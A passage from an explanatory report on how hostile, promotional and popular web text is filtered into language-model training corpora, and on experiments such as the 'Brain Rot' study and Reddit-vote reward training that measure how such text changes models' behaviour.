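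This estimate mixes data on sharing and writing, and from India and the United States. Its biggest weakness is that the experiments changed only a small share of users' feeds. A politician or full-time creator, who writes for the whole audience, had no reason to behave differently. If ranking works mainly by influencing what such people write, as Milli and colleagues think possible, then experiments on individual users will miss most of its effect. Only a change to an entire platform could reveal it, and a control group would then be hard to find.

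### Hostility on platforms without ranking

Researchers can also study discussions from before engagement-based feeds existed. Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, had no algorithm to promote the posts that got the most reactions. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compares Usenet with seven later platforms, using about 500 million comments spanning 34 years. It counts a comment as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.6. The table shows the results for news discussions, which the paper covers on seven of the eight platforms, and the range across all the topics studied.

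| Platform | Years of news discussions | Toxic comments, news | Toxic comments, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | 9% | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 7% | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2016 | 6% | 4–6% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 19% | 10–19% |
| Reddit | 2018 | 9% | 1–9% |
| Telegram | 2018–2022 | 2% | 2–12% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | 7% | 7–8% |

Avalle and colleagues found that Usenet was about as hostile as Twitter, so people can be rude to each other without a ranking algorithm. They conclude that lasting features of human behaviour play a central part in online hostility. They also found that longer conversations were more toxic on nearly every platform, old or new.

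The comparison doesn't prove that ranking has no effect. Usenet had little moderation, while Twitter and Facebook removed some of their worst posts, so ranking could have added hostility that moderators then removed. Voat and Gab, two lightly moderated sites from the social media era, were much more toxic than Usenet, with toxic comments making up 13% of Gab's feed. The platforms also attracted different people. Kumar and colleagues found a rate of 0.8% on Reddit, but they used a much stricter cut-off, so their figure can't be compared with these.

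Topic affected toxicity at least as much as platform did. On Reddit, 9% of comments about news were toxic, compared with 1% of comments about science. A corpus could therefore become more hostile because it contains more comments about news, even if people discuss each topic as politely as before.

### Copies, quotations and extra replies

Quotation can also make a hostile post take up more of a corpus, even if nobody writes in a more hostile way. If a senator insults a rival, newspapers quote the insult, bloggers quote the newspapers, and people paste it into forums to condemn it. Each quotation gives a crawler another copy to collect. Rathje and colleagues' results make it plausible that attacks on opponents get quoted more than other posts, but their study counted shares, and a share often creates no new text that a crawler can reach. On the platform that Kalra studied, people typically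 shared posts through other services such as WhatsApp, where messages are private.

A little evidence suggests that hostile posts also make people write more. In the browser experiment, participants whose extension hid toxic posts wrote 0.86 fewer tweets a day (against an average of 2.8) on their phones, where the extension hid nothing. In the browser, the combined number of likes, posts and retweets on Twitter did not change significantly. It is not known how many extra pages of argument this effect has added to the web.

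### Headlines, search pages, advertising and reviews

Publishers competed for attention long before social media, and the early clickbait site Upworthy left unusually good records of how it did so. It routinely showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. Each experiment tested headlines for a single story, so differences in clicks came from the wording rather than the event.

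In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would turn 139 clicks per 10,000 views into about 142. That gain might matter to a publisher with millions of readers, but it is far too small to make publishers write only negative headlines. Upworthy's editors used slightly more positive words than negative ones. The most common positive word was "love", and the most common negative word was "wrong".

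Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) extended this research to words about group identity in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, using 43,932 headlines. As the title indicates, a headline can attract more readers with both negative words and identity words than with either alone. But a headline is a small part of an article, and neither result shows that the rest of the article became more negative.

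Other commercial text is under different pressures. The direction of each pressure is fairly clear from who gets paid, but its size is harder to establish. The account that follows is not supported by evidence comparable to the Upworthy experiments.

Many websites earn money from search engine visitors, so their owners find out what people search for and publish pages that match. Tenants search for help when a landlord keeps their deposit, but rarely when the landlord returns it on time. The web therefore fills with advice about bad landlords, much of it nearly identical because many sites compete for the same visitors. The tone is usually patient and helpful, so the pages would get ordinary toxicity scores. But they over-represent landlords who behave badly, for the same reason that Gordon and Van Durme found so many plane crashes in web text.

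Promotional copy distorts in the other direction, making people's conduct look better than it is. A company's website describes passionate staff and delighted customers because the company is paying for the description. Hotels don't mention a surly night porter, and employers rarely admit in job advertisements that the manager shouts. Such text can be polite and still give a false picture of how people treat each other. A model that learned about workplaces only from recruitment pages would greatly overestimate how enthusiastic employees are.

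Product reviews tend to bunch at the extremes because people with strong opinions are more likely to write them. Suppose that, of 1,000 customers, 100 hate a product, 600 find it adequate and 300 love it. If 20% of those who hate it, 2% of those who find it adequate and 10% of those who love it write reviews, the product will receive 20 bad reviews, 12 middling ones and 30 glowing ones. Customers who find the product adequate make up 60% of the total but write only 19% of the reviews. Yet if we score the three opinions as −1, 0 and +1, the average is 0.20 among customers and 0.16 in the reviews, so someone who checked only the average would conclude that the reviews were representative. Sellers also push reviews towards praise by asking happy customers to write them or paying for fake ones.

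A corpus that contains both flattery and outrage can still misrepresent ordinary life. A restaurant's website praises its devoted chef, its reviews describe the best and worst meals of people's lives, and the local paper mentions it when a customer throws a plate. The average tone of these texts could be neutral, although none of them describes an ordinary dinner. A filter for high toxicity scores would remove some of the insults but leave the advertising.

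## Tracing which online text reaches a training set

Most of what people write online never reaches a language model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reduced 240 trillion tokens of web text to a training set of 3.8 trillion, about 1.6% of the original. Whether a model is trained on hostile or flattering text therefore depends on what developers keep as well as what people write.

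For the best-known models, outsiders can't check what text developers kept. Li and colleagues point out that even the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose models anyone can download, have not released their training sets. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found no account of how the developers of GPT-4, Claude or Grok-2 had filtered harmful text out of their training data. The evidence therefore has to come from corpora whose makers published their methods. The table shows four of these corpora.

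| Corpus | Tokens | Source | How its makers chose pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 160 billion | Common Crawl | Simple rules and a list of banned words |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | Common Crawl | A classifier that looks for educational text |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | Common Crawl, 2013–2022 | Simple rules, then the top 10% according to a quality classifier |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | About 76% Common Crawl and 14% scientific PDFs, plus code and other text | Simple rules, then a quality cut-off that depends on the topic |

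DCLM-Baseline (DCLM from here on) is the corpus Li and colleagues built. Dolma 3 Mix is the main training set described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models.

### From a crawl to a corpus

All four corpora rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler skips sites whose owners opt out, and it can't read private messages or pages behind a login. The archive therefore lacks much of what people write to each other.

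Next, a program extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, copyright notices and other clutter. The amount of text kept depends on the program. In a sample of about 900,000 pages, Common Crawl's own text files averaged 6,580 characters per page, while the program that Li and colleagues chose averaged 3,227.

Rule-based filters then remove pages that are very short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or come from blocked addresses. These rules test form rather than tone, so a long, well-punctuated tirade can pass while a page with a two-line thank-you note may be too short. A language filter removes pages that don't seem to be in the right language, which is English for most of these corpora.

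A quality classifier scores each remaining page, and developers keep those above a cut-off. They train the classifier on two sets of text, one of examples they like and one of ordinary web pages, and it learns which words are typical of each. Its only standard of quality comes from this training, so the choice of examples for the first set strongly affects which pages are kept.

Developers also remove duplicates, which undoes some of the copying that gives hostile posts a larger share of the web. If fifty sites republish the same article about a senator's insult, a corpus may keep one copy. But when fifty journalists each write their own article quoting the insult, most of those articles will probably remain, because they share only the quotation.

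Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources and decide how much of each to use. The order of the steps varies. *OLMo* (2024) describes an earlier version of Dolma whose makers filtered by language first and removed duplicates only after filtering for quality and content.

### How many pages with comments survive

Comment sections are an obvious place to look for hostility, and one recent measurement shows how many pages with comments get through the filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran such pages through filters from Dolma 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. The share that survived all three was

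0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055

or about 5.5%. Out of 1,000 pages with comments, 288 would pass the rules, 116 would also pass the language filter, and 55 would reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues had replaced the original comments with text of their own. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages survived.

Much of this loss comes from the language filter, which removes pages because they aren't in English, whether or not they have comments. If the filter removed only non-English pages, and the rules removed English pages at the same rate as others, an English page with comments would have about a 13.6% chance (0.288 × 0.471) of being kept.

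Filtering changes w, the relative chance that a hostile act ends up in text, only if hostile and friendly pages survive at different rates. If filters discard 94.5% of both, the corpus shrinks but the proportions stay the same. Graf and colleagues did not compare hostile comments with friendly ones, so we can't tell from their figures whether filtering raises or lowers w.

### Where votes decide what developers keep

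Some developers have used popularity as a sign of quality. The best-known case is WebText, the training set for OpenAI's GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain that many pages in Common Crawl were unintelligible and that checking a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much. They relied on Reddit users' votes instead, collecting every page linked from a post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for upvotes minus downvotes. This gave 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents.

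WebText contains the pages that Reddit posts linked to, not the posts themselves. A furious thread about a news story would not have been included, though the story itself might have been. Links needed at least three karma, a low bar that excludes ignored and disliked links but doesn't single out viral ones. Radford and colleagues took this score as a sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A page can be any of these without describing typical behaviour, so a page about a landlord who does something bizarre has a better chance of inclusion than a page about one who repairs the boiler. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* praises the method as "decentralized curation by design".

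GPT-2's Reddit rule also influenced which web pages GPT-3 was trained on. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of GPT-3 trained a quality classifier on Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText, then used it to remove web pages that looked too different. A page could now be included without a Reddit vote if it resembled pages that had one.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues also used votes to select examples for a classifier, and some of these examples were Reddit posts themselves. They gave the classifier 200,000 good examples. Half were questions and answers from the Reddit community "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers took the answer with the highest karma from each thread, provided that it scored at least 5 and the thread had at least three comments. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification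 for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic dataset for general-purpose assistants. They used 200,000 random web pages as contrasting examples.

Li and colleagues chose this combination because it produced better models. A model trained on the pages their classifier selected scored 41.0 on their main set of tests. The score fell to 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and to 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, which follows the old rule of trusting pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The new classifier also relied partly on upvotes, because it learned to imitate upvoted explanations. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and language skills, but not whether the model had an accurate picture of how people behave.

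*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) shows which sites this classifier favours when selecting text from RefinedWeb, another large web corpus. Reddit made up only 0.53% of the text it kept, or about one character in 190, but that was at least eight times Reddit's share of a random sample. The 15th-largest site in that sample had 0.06%, and Reddit ranked lower. The classifier also favoured Physics Forums, Slashdot, Hacker News and several question-and-answer sites for programmers and mathematicians.

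The classifier scores some kinds of discussion higher than others. "Why", "Answer:" and "ELI5" ("Explain Like I'm Five") count strongly in a page's favour, while "Comment", "Comments", "Posted" and "Re:" count against it. A physics student's question with a patient reply therefore has a good chance of scoring well, but a news story followed by two hundred comments may score poorly. Selecting for engagement may well have made the corpus more polite here, because people in that community vote for clear explanations. Some feeds reward reply counts, but karma depends on votes, so a post that provokes a hundred angry replies gets no karma from them and may lose some if the same people vote it down.

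Other developers have adopted this classifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using it to pick web text for a late stage of training, with a looser cut-off that kept about 66% of the pages. The tastes of one Reddit community have therefore influenced models whose developers never collected its posts.

Companies can also get posts directly from the platforms. Reddit signed agreements in 2024 that gave Google and then OpenAI access to its content, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, trains on public posts from its sister company X. These arrangements could put far more conversation into a corpus than a crawl would, and a direct feed can include the vote or like counts that a developer would need to favour popular posts. The companies have not disclosed how much of this text they use in pretraining or whether they select it by popularity. A developer who pays for a whole archive may simply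 apply the usual quality filters.

### When a filter adds skew

A filter meant to remove bad pages can increase the skew. Stranisci and Hardmeier built a quality filter from an open copy of WebText, imitating the method used for GPT-3. They tested it on sentences that mention a named person, taken from a 2024 crawl. It removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful.

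The filter therefore kept 69.3% of harmful sentences and 55% of all sentences. The ratio of these rates is 1.26, so harmful sentences were about a quarter more common in the filtered text than in the original. In the earlier example with h = 1% and w = 10, the filter would raise w to 12.6 and the hostile share of text from about 9% to 11%. A filter built from Wikipedia pages was closer to neutral, with a ratio of about 1.06.

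The word lists and classifiers that did the flagging make mistakes, and sentences that mention people by name are not typical of web text. The result is still evidence against treating quality as a stand-in for civility, since a newspaper report of a brutal crime can be extremely well written.

Filters can also distort a corpus by removing some people's speech more often than others'. *Data Caricatures*, by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), examines this for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he at home" can mean "he is at home", and "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. The researchers used a classifier to look for African American Language in 12 open corpora.

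Very few documents in the training sets were mainly in African American Language. The share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers wanted educational text, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. It was 0.007% in RedPajama, or about one document in 14,000, 0.01% in DCLM and about 0.08% in C4. Three native speakers checked samples from C4 and found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents that the classifier had picked out. Some of the others were lists of rappers' names.

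Much of the language that got in was not everyday speech. About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a low estimate. The native speakers also thought 51% of the texts with features of the language probably didn't come from someone who speaks it. Most of those seemed to be machine-generated, but others were forum posts or messages from companies that had borrowed the style to sell things. The study doesn't give a figure for social media posts as a whole.

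C4's list of banned words shows how a filter can make such a shortage worse. Deas and colleagues counted documents in C4 with and without the list. The list reduced the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It reduced documents in African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, which is nearly five times the rate for the whole corpus.

More recent filters have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is a little surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any African American Language.

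Filters are only part of the problem, because people rarely publish transcripts of their conversations, whereas lyrics are all over the web. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics and tweets. The banned-word list even reduced the overlap with lyrics from nearly 15% to 12%. Filtering thus left less African American Language in C4, but lyrics made up a slightly smaller proportion of what remained. A developer who wanted more natural speech would have to find new sources as well as change the filters.

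The same word list removed a larger share of mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%) in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, largely because it targets sexual words. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed by word lists and toxicity classifiers. Removing such pages may be sensible, but it also changes which women appear in the training data.

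### What pulls the other way

A corpus also contains text that has little to do with winning attention. *Dolma* (2024) lists scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia, Wikibooks and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg among its sources. Nearly a quarter of the text in Dolma 3 Mix comes from outside Common Crawl, much of it from scientific PDFs. After the main training, the Olmo 3 developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of their earlier text with mathematics, code, general-knowledge questions and examples of following instructions.

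Such sources reduce the hostile share of the corpus as a whole, but they may not change what a model expects of people. Suppose a developer doubles a corpus by adding computer code. The share of hostile text halves, but the words "my landlord" hardly ever appear in code, so a model will still expect a complaint to follow them. To correct that expectation, the new text has to show landlords, or at least people in similar situations, behaving in more ordinary ways.

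Books can do this better than code because novels and biographies are full of people. But books have their own distortions, since authors need plots. A reader of Victorian novels, for example, might overestimate how often people inherit money from relatives they didn't know. Reference works are usually calm in tone, but an encyclopedia's history pages still cover many more wars than quiet years.

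Educational filters change the mix of sites in the web portion. *Predictive Data Selection* compares several filters and reports that Wikipedia's share rose from 0.36% in a random sample to 0.85% in the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier chose. Britannica, a physics news site and medical journals were among the largest sources. The Guardian, the New York Times, the Huffington Post and several amateur fiction sites dropped out of the top 15. This shift probably reduces hostility, since Avalle and colleagues found toxic comments to be much rarer in Reddit's science discussions than in its news discussions. But it also removes stories in which people fall in love or look after a sick friend. Models trained on the filtered text did well on exam questions and worse on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage.

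Adding respected sources to training data doesn't always improve a model. Li and colleagues found that mixing Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange into weaker web corpora improved their models, but adding them to the stronger DCLM corpus lowered the average test score from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who cares mainly about test scores might therefore leave out the sources that would balance the web's picture of people. The experiment used a model of only 1.4 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

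### Model-written web text

Language models write or edit text on a fast-growing share of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

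Programs that detect model-written text make errors, so Visokay and colleagues combined two of them and corrected the results. They used pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published model-written text, to measure how often the detectors flag human writing as model-written, and labelled test texts to measure how often they miss text from models. The resulting figure of a quarter includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so it doesn't mean that models wrote a quarter of the words.

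The 24% covers both old and new pages. The share among new pages is probably higher, because the total is rising so fast. If a fifth of pages were replaced each year and the rest never changed, an annual rise of 8.1 points would require the share among new pages to be about 40 points higher than among the pages they replaced. That turnover rate is invented, and owners also rewrite existing pages, so the calculation only shows how far apart the two shares could be.

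Estimates of AI use in new text vary widely with the type of text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles American newspapers published in summer 2025. They also cite Graphite's research on new English-language web articles, which found that the AI share rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

Model-written text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by how many other sites link to them and how well connected those linking sites are. In the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained model-written or model-edited text. In the least connected group, which includes a dog-walking service and a German hair salon, 27.5% did. The two least connected groups account for about four-fifths of the total increase in such text.

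Many of these obscure sites belong to small businesses, so much of the new text is probably promotional. The models that produce it have also usually had post-training that favours politeness, so the text may make the web seem friendlier than real life. Nobody has measured this effect, and people also use models to write political posts and spam.

Developers can avoid most of this text by using older crawls. Li and colleagues left out everything from 2023 onwards for that reason, so their corpus doesn't cover later events. Developers who use newer crawls depend on their filters, which may not help. Half of the good examples used to train the DCLM classifier came from a synthetic dataset, and the words that raise a page's score include "assistant.", "AI" and "Additionally,". A web page written by a chatbot could therefore score well because of its style. Li and colleagues kept such pages out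 of their own corpus, but a developer who applied the same classifier to a 2026 crawl might select for them.

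## Testing the effect of popular posts on a model

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from popular posts by training them on popular tweets and comparing them with a control group that got the same training on other tweets. One of their models scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy before the experiment and 75.7 after training on short, popular posts.

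News reports such as *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) presented the damage as something that happens to AI in general. Xing and colleagues have since made their paper more cautious. They added "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" to the title, and where they first wrote that data quality is a cause of decline, they now write that the social effects of data "could be" one.

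### How the "Brain Rot" study worked

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental dullness that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing and colleagues defined such content in two ways and applied both definitions to about a million public tweets.

Under one definition, based on engagement, a tweet counted as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions (likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined). Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions.

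The other definition relies on content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait wording or boasts about holidays and perfect relationships. It labelled accurate, well-reasoned tweets as high quality, and these went to the control group. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators on 76% of a sample.

Each set of tweets came to 1.22 million tokens, while the DCLM corpus is about three million times as large. The experiment therefore shows the effect of briefly training a finished model on a high concentration of popular posts, but it can't reproduce what happens when those posts make up a small part of an ordinary corpus.

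The four models were Llama 3 8B from Meta and three Qwen models from Alibaba, with 7 billion, 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. All had already been post-trained as assistants. Xing and colleagues continued pretraining them on the tweets, going through each set three times. Because this training weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, they then retuned every model on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. They retuned the original models in the same way, so that the retuning could not explain any differences.

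They tested reasoning with school science questions, telling the models to think step by step. To test safety, they gave the models harmful instructions, had GPT-4o rate how risky the replies were, and rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100. A risk of 88.8 is therefore an average rating, not the share of harmful requests that the model carried out. The personality test, TRAIT, describes everyday situations and offers a choice of responses. It measures eight traits, including agreeableness and three "dark" ones: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others).

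### What happened to the models

The table shows the main results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. The last two columns show comparison groups that Xing and colleagues added when they revised the paper. One group received randomly chosen tweets, and the other text from C4, the filtered web corpus.

| Measure | Original model | Long, ignored tweets (control) | Short, popular tweets (junk) | Random tweets | C4 |
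|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 90.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | not reported | not reported |

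To summarise all four models, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups as a multiple of the spread within them:

g = J × (junk average − control average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, pooled across both. J corrects for small samples and is approximately 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of scores. With four models in each group, N = 8 and J is about 0.87. By a common rule of thumb, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Xing and colleagues treat anything above 0.3 as non-trivial.

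We can work out g for psychopathy from the scores in their appendix. The four models averaged 22.8 after the junk tweets and 11.3 after the control tweets, and the pooled standard deviation is 28.6. So g is 0.87 × 11.5 / 28.6, or 0.35.

This number combines very uneven results. Llama scored 36 points higher with junk tweets than with control tweets. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.3 with control tweets and 1.1 with junk, the 4-billion one 0.8 and 2.1, and the smallest 4.4 and 12.2. Llama accounted for 78% of the total increase, and the average increase for the other three models was only 3.3 points. The 4-billion-parameter model had scored 21.5 before the experiment, so both sets of tweets greatly lowered its psychopathy score.

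In all four models, junk tweets led to worse reasoning, riskier replies to harmful requests and lower agreeableness than control tweets did. Agreeableness fell by 11 points for Llama and by 2 to 3 points for each Qwen model.

### How much of this was due to popularity

Training on the control tweets alone raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise of 73.5 points. Popular posts can't have caused that half, because nobody had reacted to any of the control tweets. Almost any further training may disturb the personality that post-training gave the model. Psychopathy scores for models trained on C4 or random tweets would help settle this, but Xing and colleagues report none.

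For the reported measures, the size of the effect depends on the comparison. After training on junk tweets, Llama's reasoning score was 14.9 points below the control group's, but only 9.6 points below its score with random tweets and 9.4 below its score with C4. The difference in risk on harmful requests was 20.8 points against the control group but 5.7 against random tweets. Random tweets better represent what a developer would otherwise collect. Only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 100 tokens, so the control group's training data was quite unusual.

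The junk text was also both shorter and more popular than the control text. To separate the effects of length and popularity, Xing and colleagues compared short tweets with long ones and, in another comparison, popular tweets with ignored ones.

| Difference between the two groups (Llama 3 8B) | Short against long | Popular against ignored | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in reasoning | 10.0 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
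| Drop in finding information in long texts | 16.9 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Rise in risk on harmful requests | 28.6 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

Length had over four times as much effect as popularity on how the model responded to harmful requests. A model trained on long tweets, whatever their popularity, had a risk score of 61.2, practically the same as the original model, so the safety result mostly reflects the effect of short text. Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning. In this collection, popularity had almost no correlation with length or the quality labels, so they are unlikely to explain that result. The separate comparisons of length and popularity didn't include the personality test, so they don't show whether popularity affected the psychopathy score.

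Mixtures of junk and control tweets offer another check, because if junk causes an effect, more of it should generally have more effect. As expected, Llama's reasoning score fell with each increase in junk, from 72.1 with none to 71.2 at 20%, 69.3 at 50%, 64.1 at 80% and 57.2 at 100%. Its psychopathy score was less consistent. It went from 39.7 with no junk to 39.3 at 20%, fell to 29.4 at 50%, then rose to 74.1 at 80% and 75.7 at 100%. Under the content definition, the mixture with 80% junk produced the lowest psychopathy score of all, 9.3.

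The first version of *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!* suggests that these scores are unstable. It allowed control tweets up to 500 reactions, whereas the current version allows none. In the first version, the half-and-half mixture gave a psychopathy score of 57.2, compared with 29.4 in the current version, and the control group's risk on harmful requests was 77.6, compared with 68.0. The junk result is the same in both versions, so the difference in risk between junk and control grew from 11.2 points to 20.8. Both versions give one score per mixture, and neither indicates how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

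The study is also weak evidence about the effects of hostile text, because the popular tweets were mostly mild. Their average toxicity score was 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.031 for the control tweets. The difference was larger under the content definition (0.054 against 0.017), but the personality results there were milder and more mixed. Psychopathy rose from 25.8 to 46.1, while narcissism fell and agreeableness rose 11 points. Xing and colleagues suggest that anger, gloom and talk about oneself in the popular tweets may have contributed to the personality changes, but they say they haven't shown this. Experiments with text from the forum 4chan test the effects of hostility much more directly.

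Posts with a total of 500 reactions can also be different kinds of writing. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict engagement from the text of posts on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, after adjusting for audience size and timing. Personal, positive and friendly posts tended to get more likes on all three platforms. Posts with insults and attacks on people's identity tended to get more shares on X, while posts with reasoning, nuance and compassion tended to get more on Mastodon. A junk set chosen by adding likes to retweets may therefore include both affectionate jokes and abuse, and a model could learn quite different things from each.

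Finally, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its conduct. Xing and colleagues did not report whether the Llama model with a psychopathy score of 75.7 insulted or manipulated anyone in conversation. The training had also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which could change how it picks from a list of answers. Its higher risk on harmful requests is closer to a measure of behaviour, but a model that explains how to pick a lock may still be friendly to the person asking.

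### Replies and attempted repairs

Xing and colleagues have answered several of these objections. They defend the personality test by pointing out that it asks the model what to do in concrete situations rather than asking it to describe itself. The test's makers also varied the situations widely and found that rewording them changed the results little. This is a fair reply to the worry that a model just repeats flattering descriptions of itself, but it doesn't explain why the psychopathy score rose so much in only one of the four models.

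The evidence that shortness doesn't fully explain the effect is stronger, at least for reasoning. The model trained on short tweets of any popularity got 402 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and 30% of those errors came from answering without any reasoning. The model trained on short, popular tweets got 501 wrong, with about 75% of the errors coming from answering without reasoning. Repetition is an unlikely cause, since the popular tweets contained fewer duplicates than the control tweets and a similar variety of words.

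Xing and colleagues also trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the popular tweets, to show that the effect isn't confined to small models. Its score on the science questions, this time without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They didn't train a control group at this size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, random tweets had lowered the same score by about as much, from 47.5 to 42.3, so the larger model's decline may have little to do with popularity.

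They also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model's parameters. At a tenth of the usual rate, the difference between junk and control on the long-text test shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Junk still did worse, but a developer who used the lower rate would see much less damage.

Xing and colleagues concede that Twitter can't stand in for all social media. They say the shares of junk in their mixtures are experimental doses and don't represent the make-up of any real corpus. They see the main risk in continual pretraining, where a developer might update a finished model with a batch of recent posts without diluting them in a larger corpus.

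Attempts to undo the damage partly worked. Six rounds of revising answers using GPT-4o-mini's feedback on flaws in the reasoning reduced skipped reasoning to about the original level. The model made more errors than before when it revised its answers using its own criticism. Retuning on 50,000 examples instead of 5,000 helped more than further training on clean text, but the model still scored 17.3 points worse than the original on reasoning, 9 points worse on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests.

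The damage may not be permanent. The 50,000 examples contained about six million tokens of general instructions and answers, and didn't focus on refusing harmful requests. Companies use far more post-training, including safety training. Xing and colleagues didn't report whether retuning lowered the psychopathy score.

No independent replication of the personality result seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), which compared methods of choosing training text on a mixture modelled on the study's data. The mixture contained 5,000 good samples and 45,000 junk ones, and 87.6% of what the best method selected was good. The follow-up tested long-text and science skills but not personality. It described junk as short fragments, excessive links and degraded text, which is rather different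 from popular tweets.

### Rewarding a model for winning votes

Training on popular posts is an indirect way to teach a model what people approve of. A developer could instead reward the model for replies that people would vote for. Scott and Roberts (2026) did this with Reddit votes in *KARMA*, hoping to teach models to "read the room", for example by judging when a joke would be welcome or a blunt answer unwelcome.

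Scott and Roberts first trained a reward model, a small model that scores replies, on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. It learned to predict whether a comment would get at least 40% as many votes as the comment above it, and was right 71% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train six open models of various sizes to write replies that the reward model would score highly, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

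Scott and Roberts trained each model twice, once with prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and once with Reddit threads. The reward was the same both times, so any difference between the two versions comes from the training text. The table gives scores for toxicity and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Toxicity: original | After chat | After Reddit | Truthfulness: original | After chat | After Reddit |
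|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
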